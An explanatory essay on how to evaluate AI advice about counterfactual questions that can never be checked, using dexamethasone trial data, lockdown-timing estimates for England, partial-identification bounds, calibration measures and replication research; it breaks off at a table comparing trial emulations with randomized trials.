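# Evaluating AI advice on questions whose answers can never be checked by experiment

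## What makes a question impossible to check?

A question is uncheckable when it asks about the effect of some action and no future observation will reveal the answer. For example, a woman whose father survived severe Covid-19 might ask an AI system whether he would have lived without the steroid the hospital gave him, or a civil servant might ask how many deaths England's first lockdown prevented. An AI system will answer both, perhaps with a probability or a range. The usual way to judge an adviser is to compare its answers with what turned out to be true. That is impossible here because no one can observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the steroid or the lockdown.

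### Two outcomes, one of them visible

Statisticians describe the difficulty in terms of potential outcomes, the outcomes that one person or place would have with a treatment, Y(1), and without it, Y(0). For the father, Y is 1 if he is alive after 28 days and 0 if he is dead. The effect of the drug on him is Y(1) − Y(0). A value of 1 means the drug saved him, 0 that it made no difference, and −1 that it killed him. The average treatment effect is the mean of these differences over a group.

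Nobody can observe the effect of a treatment on a single unit, because that would require observing both Y(1), the unit's outcome with the treatment, and Y(0), its outcome without it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the "fundamental problem of causal inference." If four patients, A, B, C and D, enter a trial and chance assigns A and C to the drug, we can observe Y(1) only for A and C, and Y(0) only for B and D.

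| Patient | Received the drug | Y(1) | Y(0) | Y(1) − Y(0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 1 | ? | ? |
| B | no | ? | 1 | ? |
| C | yes | 0 | ? | ? |
| D | no | ? | 0 | ? |

Half of the outcomes are missing, so the entire last column is missing too. Neither longer follow-up nor better instruments would help.

Unlike an individual's effect, the average effect can be estimated, because the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means, mean Y(1) minus mean Y(0), and each of those means can come from different people. Suppose the hidden cells showed that the drug would save A and D, while B would live and C would die either way. The true average effect would be 2/4, or 0.5. The trial in the table gives a difference of 0, because one of the two treated patients lived and so did one of the two untreated. But random assignment could have picked any of six pairs for treatment, and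 the six resulting differences are 1, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 0, whose mean is 0.5. Random assignment is therefore right on average, and the error due to chance shrinks in a large trial. Letting doctors choose who gets the drug doesn't guarantee either result. If they always gave it to patients like C and D, because those looked frailest, the difference would be 0 however many patients there were.

However large the trial, the question marks stay where they are. The father's drug, dexamethasone, is a good example because the evidence on it is so strong. In RECOVERY, a large British trial of Covid-19 treatments, Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021) found that among patients on mechanical ventilators 29.3% of those assigned to dexamethasone died within 28 days, against 41.4% of those under usual care. That is about 12 extra survivors for every 100 patients treated. But some 59 in 100 survived without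 the drug, and nothing in the data marks the father as one of the 12 or one of the 59. (The averages do restrict the possible answers somewhat, which is where bounds come in.)

The average effect of 0.12 cannot be the drug's effect on him, because when the outcome is life or death, each patient's effect is 1, 0 or −1. The average also differs between groups. Among patients who needed no respiratory support, Horby and colleagues recorded deaths of 17.8% with dexamethasone and 14.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance but does not suggest a benefit. When effects vary this much and we want to know about one person, the average, as Holland put it, "may be irrelevant, no matter how carefully we estimate it".

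Some questions about a single case can be answered, such as whether flicking a switch turned on the light. Holland used that example to show that people assume the room would have responded to the switch in the same way a minute earlier or later, and that trying it once doesn't affect the next try. Nobody can prove either assumption, but both are safe for a light switch. They fail for the father, because no one can return him to the day of his admission and withhold the drug.

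### Why the answer never comes

The father's case is less difficult to assess in one respect, because there is a reliable average for similar cases. A national policy has no such average. England had only one March 2020, so nobody could run a trial that randomly assigned lockdown across many copies of the country.

In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry stated in its *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant approximately 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020. The number matches a result from Knock, Whittles and colleagues at Imperial College London (2021). In *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, they fitted a model of transmission to data on deaths, hospital admissions and tests, and reran it with different lockdown dates. Locking down a week earlier reduced the first-wave toll from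 an estimated 48,600 to 25,600, with a 95% range of 15,900 to 38,400. Locking down a week later raised it to 132,800. In this model, the lockdown of 23 March therefore led to about 84,000 fewer deaths than one a week later, but 23,000 more than one a week earlier. As Holland stressed, an effect is always relative to an alternative, so "how many deaths did the lockdown prevent?" has no answer until the asker specifies the alternative.

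Other researchers dispute the model itself. Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, rebuilt an earlier version of it. The Imperial team had let the trend in transmission change only on 12 dates, each the date of a government announcement or measure. Wood and Wit substituted a smooth curve that could bend at any date to fit the data, and corrected two assumptions about the timing of the disease. In their version, R, the average number of people whom each case infects, had probably fallen below 1 some days before the lockdown began. They added that lockdowns may still have had an effect, but denied that the model gave any sound basis for estimating how many people would have died if the lockdown had begun on a different date. A third analysis, *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, estimated about 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June, though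 it assumed that both voluntary distancing and the lockdown began a week earlier.

No experiment can show what would have happened that spring if England had locked down sooner. Both sides can reproduce much of what did happen, but they disagree about what an earlier lockdown would have changed. Comparisons with countries that locked down sooner offer some evidence, but only if we assume that those countries resembled England in everything else that mattered. In *Counterfactual History* (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies expert forecasts, compared arguing from history to running experiments in which "you always get to invent the data in the control group". Political views tend to fill the gap. Tetlock recalled asking experts whether the Soviet Union would have survived into the 1990s if Ronald Reagan had never been president. Their answers followed their politics so closely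 that the question could have served as an item on a scale of ideology.

Turning the question into a forecast does not make it checkable. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) warned in *Reciprocal Scoring* against treating the difference between forecast deaths with and without a mask mandate as the mandate's effect. Governments are more likely to impose mandates when deaths are high, so a forecaster who firmly believes that masks save lives may still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one. Also, only one of the two forecasts can ever be checked, because the government will either impose a mandate or not.

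Some questions could be answered by an experiment that people cannot or should not run. The RECOVERY trial left out of its comparison any patient whose doctor thought dexamethasone definitely indicated, because the doctor would have thought it wrong to leave that patient's treatment to chance. The trial therefore has no control group for those patients, and even the average effect has to be extrapolated from others. The size of an experiment can be as firm a barrier as ethics. *Science and Trans-Science*, a 1972 paper by the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg, gives two examples. The first is low-level radiation. A dose of 30 roentgens doubles the mutation rate in mice. If the response is proportional, 150 millirems, close to the yearly dose that regulators then accepted, should raise the rate by half a percent. Detecting that rise at 95% confidence would take about 8 billion mice. The second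 is a catastrophic reactor accident with an estimated chance of one in ten million per reactor per year. Checking that estimate directly would mean running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, and even then only one accident would be expected.

Other answers will come too late to check. Karger and colleagues gave the example of how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Unlike the father's missing outcome, that number will exist one day, but nobody who needs the forecast now will be alive to check it. Even waiting wouldn't show how much a policy had lowered the toll, because there would still be only one history and no control group to compare it with.

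### Open questions and questions of value

Weinberg used the term "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that are stated in the language of science but that science cannot answer. A letter to *Minerva*, with the same title as the essay he had published there, *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that he had mixed questions science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet.

Anyone testing an adviser needs to distinguish questions that are still open from questions that can never be answered. In early 2020, nobody knew whether dexamethasone, a steroid, lowered the death rate among ventilated Covid-19 patients. Many guidelines advised against steroids or did not recommend them, and practice varied widely. The RECOVERY trial randomized patients from March to June and settled the question, so an adviser who had put a probability on the result in March could have been scored by the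 summer. Whether the drug saved a particular survivor still can't be answered. Weinberg noted that large computers had brought within reach some social science problems that once needed more labor than anyone could supply, but no computer can show what would have happened to that survivor without the drug.

Questions of value are different again because their answers have no true figure behind them, observable or not, so scoring an adviser's answers for accuracy makes little sense. Alongside its estimate of 23,000 deaths, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry stated that the lockdown "should have been introduced one week earlier". The estimate is a claim of fact that is either right or wrong, even though no one can check it. The "should" also depends on how one weighs those deaths against the harms of restriction. Wood and Wit argued that the economic shock from lockdowns carried a risk of substantial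 loss of life in later years. Two people could agree on every number and still disagree about when the lockdown should have begun.

### What every score needs

Testers have good tools for advisers who state how sure they are. Calibration is how closely an adviser's stated probabilities match how often its claims prove true. If an adviser gives each of ten claims a 70% probability and seven prove true, it is well calibrated at that level; if only four do, it is overconfident. Coverage, the equivalent measure for ranges, is the share of true values that fall inside them. About eight of ten 80% ranges should contain the true value. If only five do, coverage is 50% and the ranges are too narrow.

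The Brier score puts a number on each single forecast. It goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, who worked at the US Weather Bureau. In its usual modern form it is

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the stated probability and xᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Say that a forecaster gives rain a 90% chance on Monday and it rains, then 60% on Tuesday and it stays dry. The two squared gaps are 0.01 and 0.36, and the score is their mean, 0.185. Lower is better. A forecaster who says 50% every day scores 0.25 whatever the weather, and in a place where it rains on half the days that forecaster is also perfectly calibrated. Good calibration alone therefore does not make advice informative, which is one reason to use both measures.

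All of these measures require known outcomes. Suppose that an AI system puts the chance that the father would have died without dexamethasone at 30%. This adds 0.49 to the Brier score calculation if he would have died and 0.09 if he would have lived, but x, the outcome that determines which, is unknown and appears as a question mark in the table. The outcome would also be unknown for every other such patient, so even with a thousand of them, no one could count how many would have died and compare that with the 30% estimate. Coverage can't be checked either. No register of deaths will ever record how many people would have died under an earlier lockdown, so no one can tell whether the range of 15,900 to 38,400 contains the true number. Karger and colleagues observed that forecasting tournaments, contests that rank people by such scores, mostly avoid questions about policy effects for this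 reason.

An adviser may still be well or badly calibrated on questions that can't be checked. If these questions have definite answers, then some share of the claims it rates 30% likely is true, and that share may be near 30% or far from it. A tester can't measure that share directly, so they have to judge the adviser on other evidence.

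## How much could even perfect data settle?

Suppose a trial is so large that chance no longer matters, and 70% of patients who get the drug survive, compared with 50% of those who don't. The average effect is 20 percentage points, but the share of patients the drug saves could be anything from 20% to 50%. Enrolling more patients wouldn't narrow that range.

### The share of patients saved

Patients fall into four types, according to what would happen to them with the drug and without it. Two very different mixtures of these types can produce the same trial results.

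| Type of patient | Mixture with the fewest saved | Mixture with the most saved |
|---|---|---|
| Lives only with the drug (saved) | 20% | 50% |
| Lives only without the drug (killed) | 0% | 30% |
| Lives either way | 50% | 20% |
| Dies either way | 30% | 0% |

In both mixtures 70% live with the drug and 50% live without it.

To find the limits in general, write p1 for the survival rate with the drug and p0 for the rate without it. The patients who live with the drug are those it saves plus those who live either way. The patients who live without it are those it would kill plus, again, those who live either way. Subtracting one total from the other shows that the share saved minus the share killed equals p1 − p0. Since the share killed can't be negative, the share saved is at least p1 − p0, here 20%. Everyone the drug saves lives with it, so the share can't exceed p1, which is 70%. Everyone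 it saves would also die without it, so the share can't exceed 1 − p0, which is 50%. Together:

max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ share saved ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0)

Tian and Pearl's *Probabilities of Causation* (2000) showed that survival rates alone cannot give the exact share, even when no hidden difference between the groups distorts the comparison. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) notes that people commonly misunderstand this. The same reasoning puts the share killed between 0% and 30%. Random assignment can't narrow either range because, as *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) explains, it gives no information about how the two outcomes are related within a patient.

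In the RECOVERY trial, 70.7% of ventilated Covid-19 patients survived with dexamethasone and 58.6% without it. If those rates are exact, the drug saves between 12.1% and 41.4% of such patients. The father who survived after taking it is one of the 70.7% who live with the drug, so if he was a typical ventilated patient, the chance that it saved him is between 12.1/70.7 and 41.4/70.7, or 17% to 59%. AI estimates of 20%, 30% and 55% would all fall within that range.

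More detailed data can narrow the range. In the 70% and 50% example, suppose half the patients are young, with survival of 90% with the drug and 80% without, and half are old, with survival of 50% and 20%. The formula gives 10% to 20% for the young and 30% to 50% for the old, so the overall range shrinks to between 20% and 35%. *Causes of Effects* (2021) develops this approach, using patients' characteristics and a diagram of what causes what.

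Records of what patients choose for themselves can also help. Suppose that half of all patients outside the trial take the drug and half refuse it. Among those who take it, 50% survive, compared with 70% of those who refuse. Anyone whom the drug would save must either take it and live or refuse it and die. Those groups make up 25% and 15% of all patients, so the drug saves at most 40%, whatever the patients' reasons for choosing. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains why this limit holds.

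We can get a single number only by making an assumption. If we assume the drug harms nobody, the share killed is zero and the share saved is exactly 20%. For the father, the same assumption reduces the range to its lower end, 17%. A subgroup that clearly did worse with the drug would refute the assumption, but good results in every subgroup alone wouldn't confirm it. The assumption is not easy to accept for dexamethasone, given the RECOVERY death rates among patients who needed no respiratory support.

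### When nobody randomized

Without random assignment, even the average effect is uncertain. Manski and Nagin (1998), in *Bounding Disagreements about Treatment Effects*, studied how sentencing affected reoffending among young offenders in Utah. Tabarrok (2008), in *Manski Bounds*, worked through their data on 13,197 juveniles from 1970 to 1974. Judges sent 11% of them to residential treatment. Within two years, 77% of that group and 59% of the rest had reoffended.

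If judges had sent everyone to residential treatment, the 11% who did go would have contributed 0.11 × 0.77, or about 0.085, to the overall reoffending rate. Nobody knows how the rest would have behaved, so they could have added anything from 0 to 0.89, which puts the overall rate between 0.085 and 0.975. If judges had sent nobody, the same reasoning gives a rate between 0.525 and 0.635. The average effect of residential treatment is therefore between 0.085 − 0.635 and 0.975 − 0.525, or −0.55 to 0.45, so it might have cut reoffending by as much as 55 percentage points or raised it by as much as 45. (Tabarrok gives −0.56 to 0.44; the inputs here are rounded.)

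This range has a width of 1, as it does for any outcome between 0 and 1, because everyone is missing one of their two outcomes, so the shares of people missing Y(1) and Y(0) add up to 1. Without data, we would know only that the effect was between −1 and 1. The data halve that range, but what remains always includes zero, so even unlimited data of this kind can't show whether the treatment helps or harms. Ding (2023), in *A First Course in Causal Inference*, recounts that the statistician William Cochran tried similar worst-case limits for incomplete surveys in 1953 and abandoned them because they were often too wide. The economist Charles Manski revived the idea for treatment effects in 1990, as a starting point to which researchers could add assumptions one at a time.

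Tabarrok shows how much the assumptions matter. These are the ranges for the 3,072 juveniles with two or more earlier referrals to the justice system:

| Assumption | Effect on the reoffending rate |
|---|---|
| None | −0.65 to 0.35 |
| Judges choose whichever sentence is likelier to prevent reoffending | −0.04 to 0.13 |
| Judges send the worst offenders to residential treatment | −0.65 to 0.02 |
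| Judges choose the better sentence, and the effect is the same in every district | 0.02 to 0.06 |
| Judges send the worst offenders, and the effect is the same in every district | −0.62 to −0.11 |
| Sentencing is as good as random | 0.02 |

If judges choose the sentence that best prevents reoffending, the juveniles they did not send to residential treatment would have reoffended at least as often there, so only those who went could have benefited. About 4% of all the juveniles went and did not reoffend, so the treatment can't have cut the overall rate by more than about 4 percentage points. If judges instead send the worst offenders, the high rate of reoffending after residential treatment partly reflects who went there, and the treatment may work very well. Sentencing habits differed between districts, so each district gives a different range of possible effects. If the effect is the same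 everywhere, it must lie where all of those ranges overlap. Under that added assumption, the same data imply that residential treatment is harmful if judges choose the best sentence for each juvenile and beneficial if they send the worst offenders.

In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, Manski (2025) calls the trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility, meaning that the more we assume, the less believable our conclusions become. In *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, Molinari (2020) describes the resulting practice of adding assumptions step by step and reporting how much each one narrows the range of possible answers.

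The same reasoning applies to England's lockdown. If we assume nothing, locking down a week earlier might have prevented all of the estimated 48,600 first-wave deaths or caused many more. If we assume only that it could not have raised the toll, it would have prevented between 0 and 48,600 deaths. Any narrower answer, including the Inquiry's 23,000, depends on further assumptions about how the virus spread and how people would have behaved.

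A range that includes zero can still guide a decision. Manski favors the choice with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between the result and the best result available. If reoffending were all that mattered in Utah, sending everyone to residential treatment could turn out 45 points worse than sending nobody, and sending nobody could turn out 55 points worse than sending everyone. Sending a randomly chosen 55% limits the possible regret to about 25 points either way, and would also create a trial that later judges could learn from. Manski acknowledges that many people object to treating similar people differently.

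### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Researchers often use sensitivity analysis to work out how badly a single estimate's assumptions would have to fail before the conclusion changed. One popular tool is the E-value, which the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele and the statistician Peng Ding introduced in 2017.

Suppose that hospital records show patients who took a drug dying at twice the rate of those who did not, a risk ratio (RR) of 2. Perhaps doctors gave it to frailer patients. If frailty is *a* times as common among the treated and multiplies the risk of death by *b*, it can produce a risk ratio of at most ab/(a + b − 1) when the drug does nothing. The E-value is the answer when *a* and *b* are equal. Setting E²/(2E − 1) equal to RR and solving gives

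E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a risk ratio of 2, the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. Frailty could explain the whole doubling in the risk of death only if it were at least 3.4 times as common among the treated and made death at least 3.4 times as likely, or if one of these ratios were lower and the other high enough to compensate, such as 2.5 and 6.

The main criticism of the E-value is that RR is its only input, so it restates the same estimate on another scale and contains no information about whether a hidden cause of that strength exists. Two studies that report a risk ratio of 2 would both get an E-value of 3.4, even if one carefully adjusted for frailty and the other ignored it. Whether 3.4 is reassuring depends on how strong the unmeasured causes are likely to be, and judging that requires knowledge of the disease and of how doctors prescribe. An AI system skips this judgment when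 it cites a large E-value as proof that an effect is real.

### Should anyone make claims that no data could test?

The statistician Philip Dawid would rather avoid such claims. In *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals* (2000), he objected that nobody can observe counterfactuals or test researchers' assumptions about them, even though the researchers' conclusions may depend on those assumptions. For example, the two mixtures of patients in the first table fit every possible trial result equally well, but the drug kills some patients in only one of them. In *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World* (2004), Dawid appealed to what he calls Jeffreys's law, that we don't need to distinguish between theories if no observation ever could. On this view, a doctor deciding about the next patient needs only the survival rates of 70% and 50%.

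Dawid distinguished questions about the effects of a cause, such as "I have a headache. Will it help if I take aspirin?", from questions about the cause of an effect, such as "My headache has gone. Is it because I took aspirin?" Only the second kind requires counterfactuals, and the daughter's question about her father is of that kind. Dawid accepted that such questions matter but warned that their answers may stay ambiguous however much data we have. More than twenty years later, in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he said he still hadn't "been able to escape counterfactuals, which annoys me."

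The journal printed Dawid's paper with comments from nine other researchers, of whom the computer scientist Judea Pearl was the most combative. Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, called the warning "either empty or self-contradictory" and compared Dawid's caution to banning division to avoid dividing by zero. He argued that if a conclusion has no practical consequences, mistaken assumptions behind it do no harm, and if it has some, we can use them to test it. To Pearl, the claim that aspirin cured a headache is shorthand for a prediction that it will help the same person next time, which we can check over several headaches. He also pointed out that comparing experimental with non-experimental data can refute some counterfactual assumptions, including the assumption that a treatment harms nobody.

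Other replies were philosophical. George Casella and Stephen Schwartz, quoted in Liu's *A Review of Causal Inference* (2008), saw Dawid's position as a revival of logical positivism, the doctrine that a statement about the world is meaningful only if observation could verify or refute it. They called that doctrine "too rigid and technically unworkable". Glenn Shafer was more sympathetic, but thought statisticians could still use counterfactuals for mathematical convenience. Dawid answered that he wanted his arguments judged "on their own merits, rather than on whether they are fashionable", and that models with untestable implications make it too easy to draw conclusions from arbitrary choices.

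Pearl's test works for headaches because they come back and a person's response to aspirin may stay much the same. It doesn't work for the father, who can't go through the same illness again, or for England in March 2020. Dawid's warning still applies in such cases, but it is a reason to give the whole range rather than to refuse to answer.

The dispute has since moved to whether doctors should act on these unobservable shares. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) concludes that when the outcome is death, a policy based on counterfactuals will generally lead to more deaths than one based on survival rates. In the mixture where the drug saves 50 patients in 100 and kills 30, someone who counts each death the drug causes twice would weigh 60 against 50 and withhold it, so 20 more patients in every 100 would die. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without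 Counterfactuals*, called the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided". Pearl and his co-author Scott Mueller had argued that it was vital for good decisions, and gave an example in which only counterfactual analysis seemed to detect a harmful treatment. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) replies that they had let only one of the two methods use all the data. With the same data and Mueller and Pearl's own minimal assumptions, it reports, both methods always agree on whether a treatment is harmful.

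Researchers also disagree more fundamentally about whether a definite answer exists at all. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, traces the dispute to Pearl's view that adding enough unobserved variables can turn any model that involves chance into one that doesn't. Dawid denies this. If Pearl is right, a complete description of the father's body and illness would determine whether he would have died without the drug. If chance remains even in a complete description, there may be only a probability that he would have died, in which case there is no definite yes or no to score an adviser against, even in principle.

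### Three meanings of "calibrated"

People who call an adviser calibrated on uncheckable questions may mean that its probabilities have proved accurate on similar questions with known answers. This is closest to the ordinary meaning of "calibrated", and it applies only to sets of claims. As Dawid put it, we can test probabilities "in the large rather than individually". It leaves open which questions count as similar and whether accuracy carries over to questions nobody can check. The two mixtures of patients show that it may not. An adviser convinced that the drug saves 20% and kills nobody would make the same forecast for every trial as one convinced that it saves 50% and kills 30%. Their records would be identical, but at least one would be badly wrong about how many patients the drug saved.

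"Calibrated" can also mean coherent. In the sense that Dawid took from the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, people are coherent if nobody can offer them a set of bets that they would accept and be certain to lose money on overall. An adviser who says that, without the drug, the father had a 30% chance of dying and an 80% chance of living is incoherent, because the two must add up to 100%. So is one who accepts the RECOVERY figures as exact and treats him as a typical ventilated patient, but puts the chance that the drug saved him at 70%, because those figures allow at most 59%. Checking for coherence can therefore expose errors even when nobody knows the right answer, but it can't show whether the beliefs fit the world. Answers of 20% and 55% are both coherent with the trial, and an adviser who gets the trial's results wrong can still be coherent.

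The remaining meaning is that the stated confidence is warranted, which requires the adviser to claim as much as the evidence supports and no more. For the father, that would mean giving the range of 17% to 59%, or giving 17% and stating the assumption that the drug harms nobody. A single figure of 30% needs a further reason, because the trial's results are equally consistent with 20% or 55%. This standard can be applied to a single claim, whereas a track record requires many. It doesn't produce a score, because reasonable people may disagree about which assumptions to accept, as the two views of Utah's judges show. A warranted answer can also be false, since a range correctly derived from a study's survival rates may not contain the true value if those rates are wrong.

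## How reliable is the research that an AI's answer rests on?

When someone asks an AI system what an untested policy would have done, its answer comes mostly from published studies that were in its training data or that it looks up. If the effects reported in those studies are exaggerated, the answer will be too, however carefully the system reasons from them. Researchers have measured how often published effects are exaggerated by repeating studies with new data and by comparing non-randomized estimates with trials of the same treatment.

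### How often findings hold up

A finding replicates when researchers ask the same question with new data and get a similar answer. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration reported its attempts to repeat 100 studies that three leading psychology journals published in 2008. As *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) recounts, 97% of the original studies had statistically significant results, which would be unlikely if there were no effect. Only 36% of the replications did, and their effects were about half as large on average. In a 2021 project on preclinical cancer research, 40% of 97 positive results replicated, and the median effect was 85% smaller than in the original studies.

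A broader test came in April 2026 from SCORE, a research credibility program funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, drew papers at random from well-known journals in fields from economics to sociology, though teams could repeat only some of them for practical reasons. They completed replications of 274 claims from 164 papers. The samples were large enough that a typical replication had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. By the usual standard, which requires a significant result with the same pattern as the original, 49% of the papers replicated. Another 40% showed no significant effect, and 10% showed a significant effect with an opposing pattern. The median effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and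 0.10 in the replications.

The replication rate depends on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues got rates from 29% to 75% using 13 criteria. The most lenient pools the old and new data, so the original result counts as evidence for itself. The strictest requires the original effect to fall inside the replication's confidence interval. A failed replication also doesn't prove the original wrong, since the participants or the setting may have differed in ways that mattered. The team repeated only positive results, which tend to include overestimates due to chance, so the replications would have found somewhat smaller effects even if every original researcher had done everything right.

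These averages are also less precise than they look. *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable* (2026) points out that the 100 data points behind the 36% are not independent. If the outcomes of SCORE's 274 replications are correlated at just 0.10, they carry about as much information as 10 independent ones, which would leave the true rate uncertain by some 30 percentage points either way. "About half" is a reasonable but rough starting point for an unfamiliar finding in these fields.

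Reanalyzing a study's original data often gives a different number from the published one. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), SCORE teams reran the original analysis of 143 papers and got the same result precisely for 54% and at least approximately for 74%. For another 100 papers, at least five analysts each reanalyzed the same data using a reasonable method of their choice. About 74% of these analyses led to the original conclusion, but only 34% gave nearly the same effect size. Similarly, in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), language models that reanalyzed original data reached the published conclusion for 80% of studies but recovered the effect size for only 24%.

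An AI's answer calls for more caution when it states the size of an effect than when it states only the direction. Passing one check of credibility is only weak evidence that a finding will replicate, because SCORE found that measures of credibility were only weakly related.

### How far to shrink an estimate

Suppose a town council rejected a tutoring program and now asks an AI system what the program would have done for pupils' test scores. The system finds one study, with an estimated gain of 0.30 standard deviations (SD) and a standard error of 0.15. The standard error measures how far chance typically moves the estimate. The estimate is twice its standard error, so it is just statistically significant. Suppose also that the true effects of programs like this one center on zero with an SD of 0.10, so about two thirds of them lie between −0.10 and 0.10.

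Estimates from such studies vary because the true effects differ, which contributes a variance of 0.10², or 0.01, and because of chance, which contributes 0.15², or 0.0225. Real differences make up only 0.01 of the total of 0.0325, or 31%. If both kinds of variation follow a bell curve, the best guess keeps that share of the estimate:

0.30 × 0.10² / (0.10² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.09

The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.083, so an 80% range for the true effect is −0.01 to 0.20. An adviser that copied the study's 80% range would give 0.11 to 0.49, which excludes the best guess. A second study of the same size would have only about a 12% chance of finding a statistically significant gain.

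Results that barely reach significance do replicate poorly. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) used data from earlier replication projects to estimate that 20% of such findings in experimental economics, 30% in psychology and 77% in the social sciences have less than a 5% chance of replicating. The adviser should reduce an estimate less when the evidence for it is stronger. If the tutoring study had a standard error of 0.05, the adviser should keep 80% of the estimate and answer 0.24.

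The answer would also be 0.24 if the original study's results were the same but true effects had an SD of 0.30 instead of 0.10. The obvious way for the adviser to estimate that SD is from the published effects of similar programs. Those effects are also inflated, and chance makes them more spread out than the true effects, so an adviser that takes them at face value will shrink the study's estimate too little. The formula also assumes that chance is the only source of error. If the researchers tried several analyses and published the best, or if the pupils who got tutoring were keener to begin with, the true effect is probably smaller still.

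### When nobody assigned the treatment

Research on hormone replacement therapy is a well-known case of many studies agreeing on a wrong conclusion. Through the 1980s and 1990s, many studies found that women who took hormones after menopause had less heart disease, often by a third or more, and doctors prescribed the hormones partly to protect the heart. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative stopped a trial that had assigned 16,608 American women to estrogen plus progestin or to a placebo. The hormone group had a 29% higher risk of coronary heart disease, and more breast cancer. In the earlier studies, women who chose hormones had tended to be healthier and better off from the start. Many women in the trial also began treatment years after menopause, and researchers still debate how much this explains the difference in results. An AI system trained on the medical literature of the mid-1990s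 would have learned from many studies that agreed, but agreement adds little evidence when the studies share a bias.

Such reversals are common among practices that researchers test. In a 2013 study, the oncologist Vinay Prasad and colleagues reviewed ten years of articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of the 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 (40%) found it no better than an older or lesser one, and 138 confirmed it. Researchers are more likely to test practices they already doubt, so the 40% figure can't be applied to medicine as a whole.

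Economists had a similar shock in 1986, when Robert LaLonde used a trial to test the methods they relied on when they had no trial. Imbens and Xu (2025) review and update his work in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*. The National Supported Work program randomly selected people with very poor job prospects to receive up to 12 months of training. Among men, the trial showed a gain of $886 in yearly earnings. LaLonde then replaced the control group with people from national surveys, as an economist without a trial would have had to do. The men in these comparison groups had earned about $14,000 or $19,000 in 1975, depending on the survey, against $3,000 for the trainees. He tried seven statistical models on six comparison groups. The estimates varied widely, and many implied that training had sharply reduced earnings.

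In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba seemed to show that the approach could work after all. They used a subset of the men whose earlier earnings were also on record, compared them only with similar people, and came close to the trial's result for that subset, $1,794. Imbens and Xu applied ten newer methods to the same men. Several methods again gave estimates near $1,794 with one survey as the comparison group, but the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420 with the other. The methods also estimated large effects on earnings from before the training began, which the training could not have caused, so the groups still differed in unmeasured ways. Imbens and Xu conclude that the close match to the trial's result may have given researchers false confidence.

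Estimates for particular kinds of people were worse. In the trial data, the estimated effects for men with different backgrounds ranged from a loss of $236 to a gain of $3,817. With survey controls, they ranged from a loss of $5,667 to a gain of $7,102, even though the average was about right. Someone who asks an AI system about one person needs these estimates for particular kinds of people.

### Better data, closer matches

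Medical researchers have since run LaLonde's test on a larger scale. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) describes RCT-DUPLICATE, a project that imitated 32 drug trials using American insurance records. For each trial, the team picked patients who would have qualified, matched those who started one drug with those who started the other on more than 100 characteristics, and compared the two groups. In one trial, a diabetes drug cut the risk of cardiovascular events by 13%. The insurance records showed a 43% reduction before matching and 18% after. Two of the trials were still running when the team made its estimates, and both trials' results were close to those estimates.

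Some imitations gave very different results from the original trials. A trial of a treatment for chronic lung disease found 15% fewer flare-ups, while the analysis of insurance records estimated 13% more. The team split the trials into two groups of 16 by how closely the records could reproduce their design, and agreement was much better in the closer group. But the team made this split only after seeing results, and it had chosen all 32 trials because they looked easy to imitate.

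Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, pooled 106 such comparisons, including those from RCT-DUPLICATE, and found weaker agreement overall. The imitations were nearly unbiased on average because their errors went in both directions and mostly cancelled out. Agreement was poorer in cancer research, where *Target trial emulation in oncology* found that only 9 of 21 imitations agreed with the trial on both significance and the size of the effect. Most researchers in this field already know the trial's result when they start, and only 17 of the 49 studies that Wang, Tang and colleagues reviewed had publicly registered a plan. Some of the agreement may therefore come from choices that steered toward the known answer.

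Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, returned to job training with far better data than LaLonde had. They used tax records covering every American adult from 1999 to 2025 to train a machine learning model on people who had not joined a program, predicting later earnings from work history, industry, family and neighborhood. They then used the model to predict what each participant would have earned without the program. The average gap between actual and predicted earnings is the estimated effect. They checked these estimates against 37 randomized trials.

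| Comparison with trials | Number of trials or pairs | Correlation of effects |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Schneeweiss, all trials | 32 | 0.82 |
| Closely imitated trials only | 16 | 0.93 |
| The remaining trials | 16 | 0.53 |
| Wang and colleagues, all pairs | 106 | 0.58 |
| Closely imitated pairs only | 62 | 0.83 |
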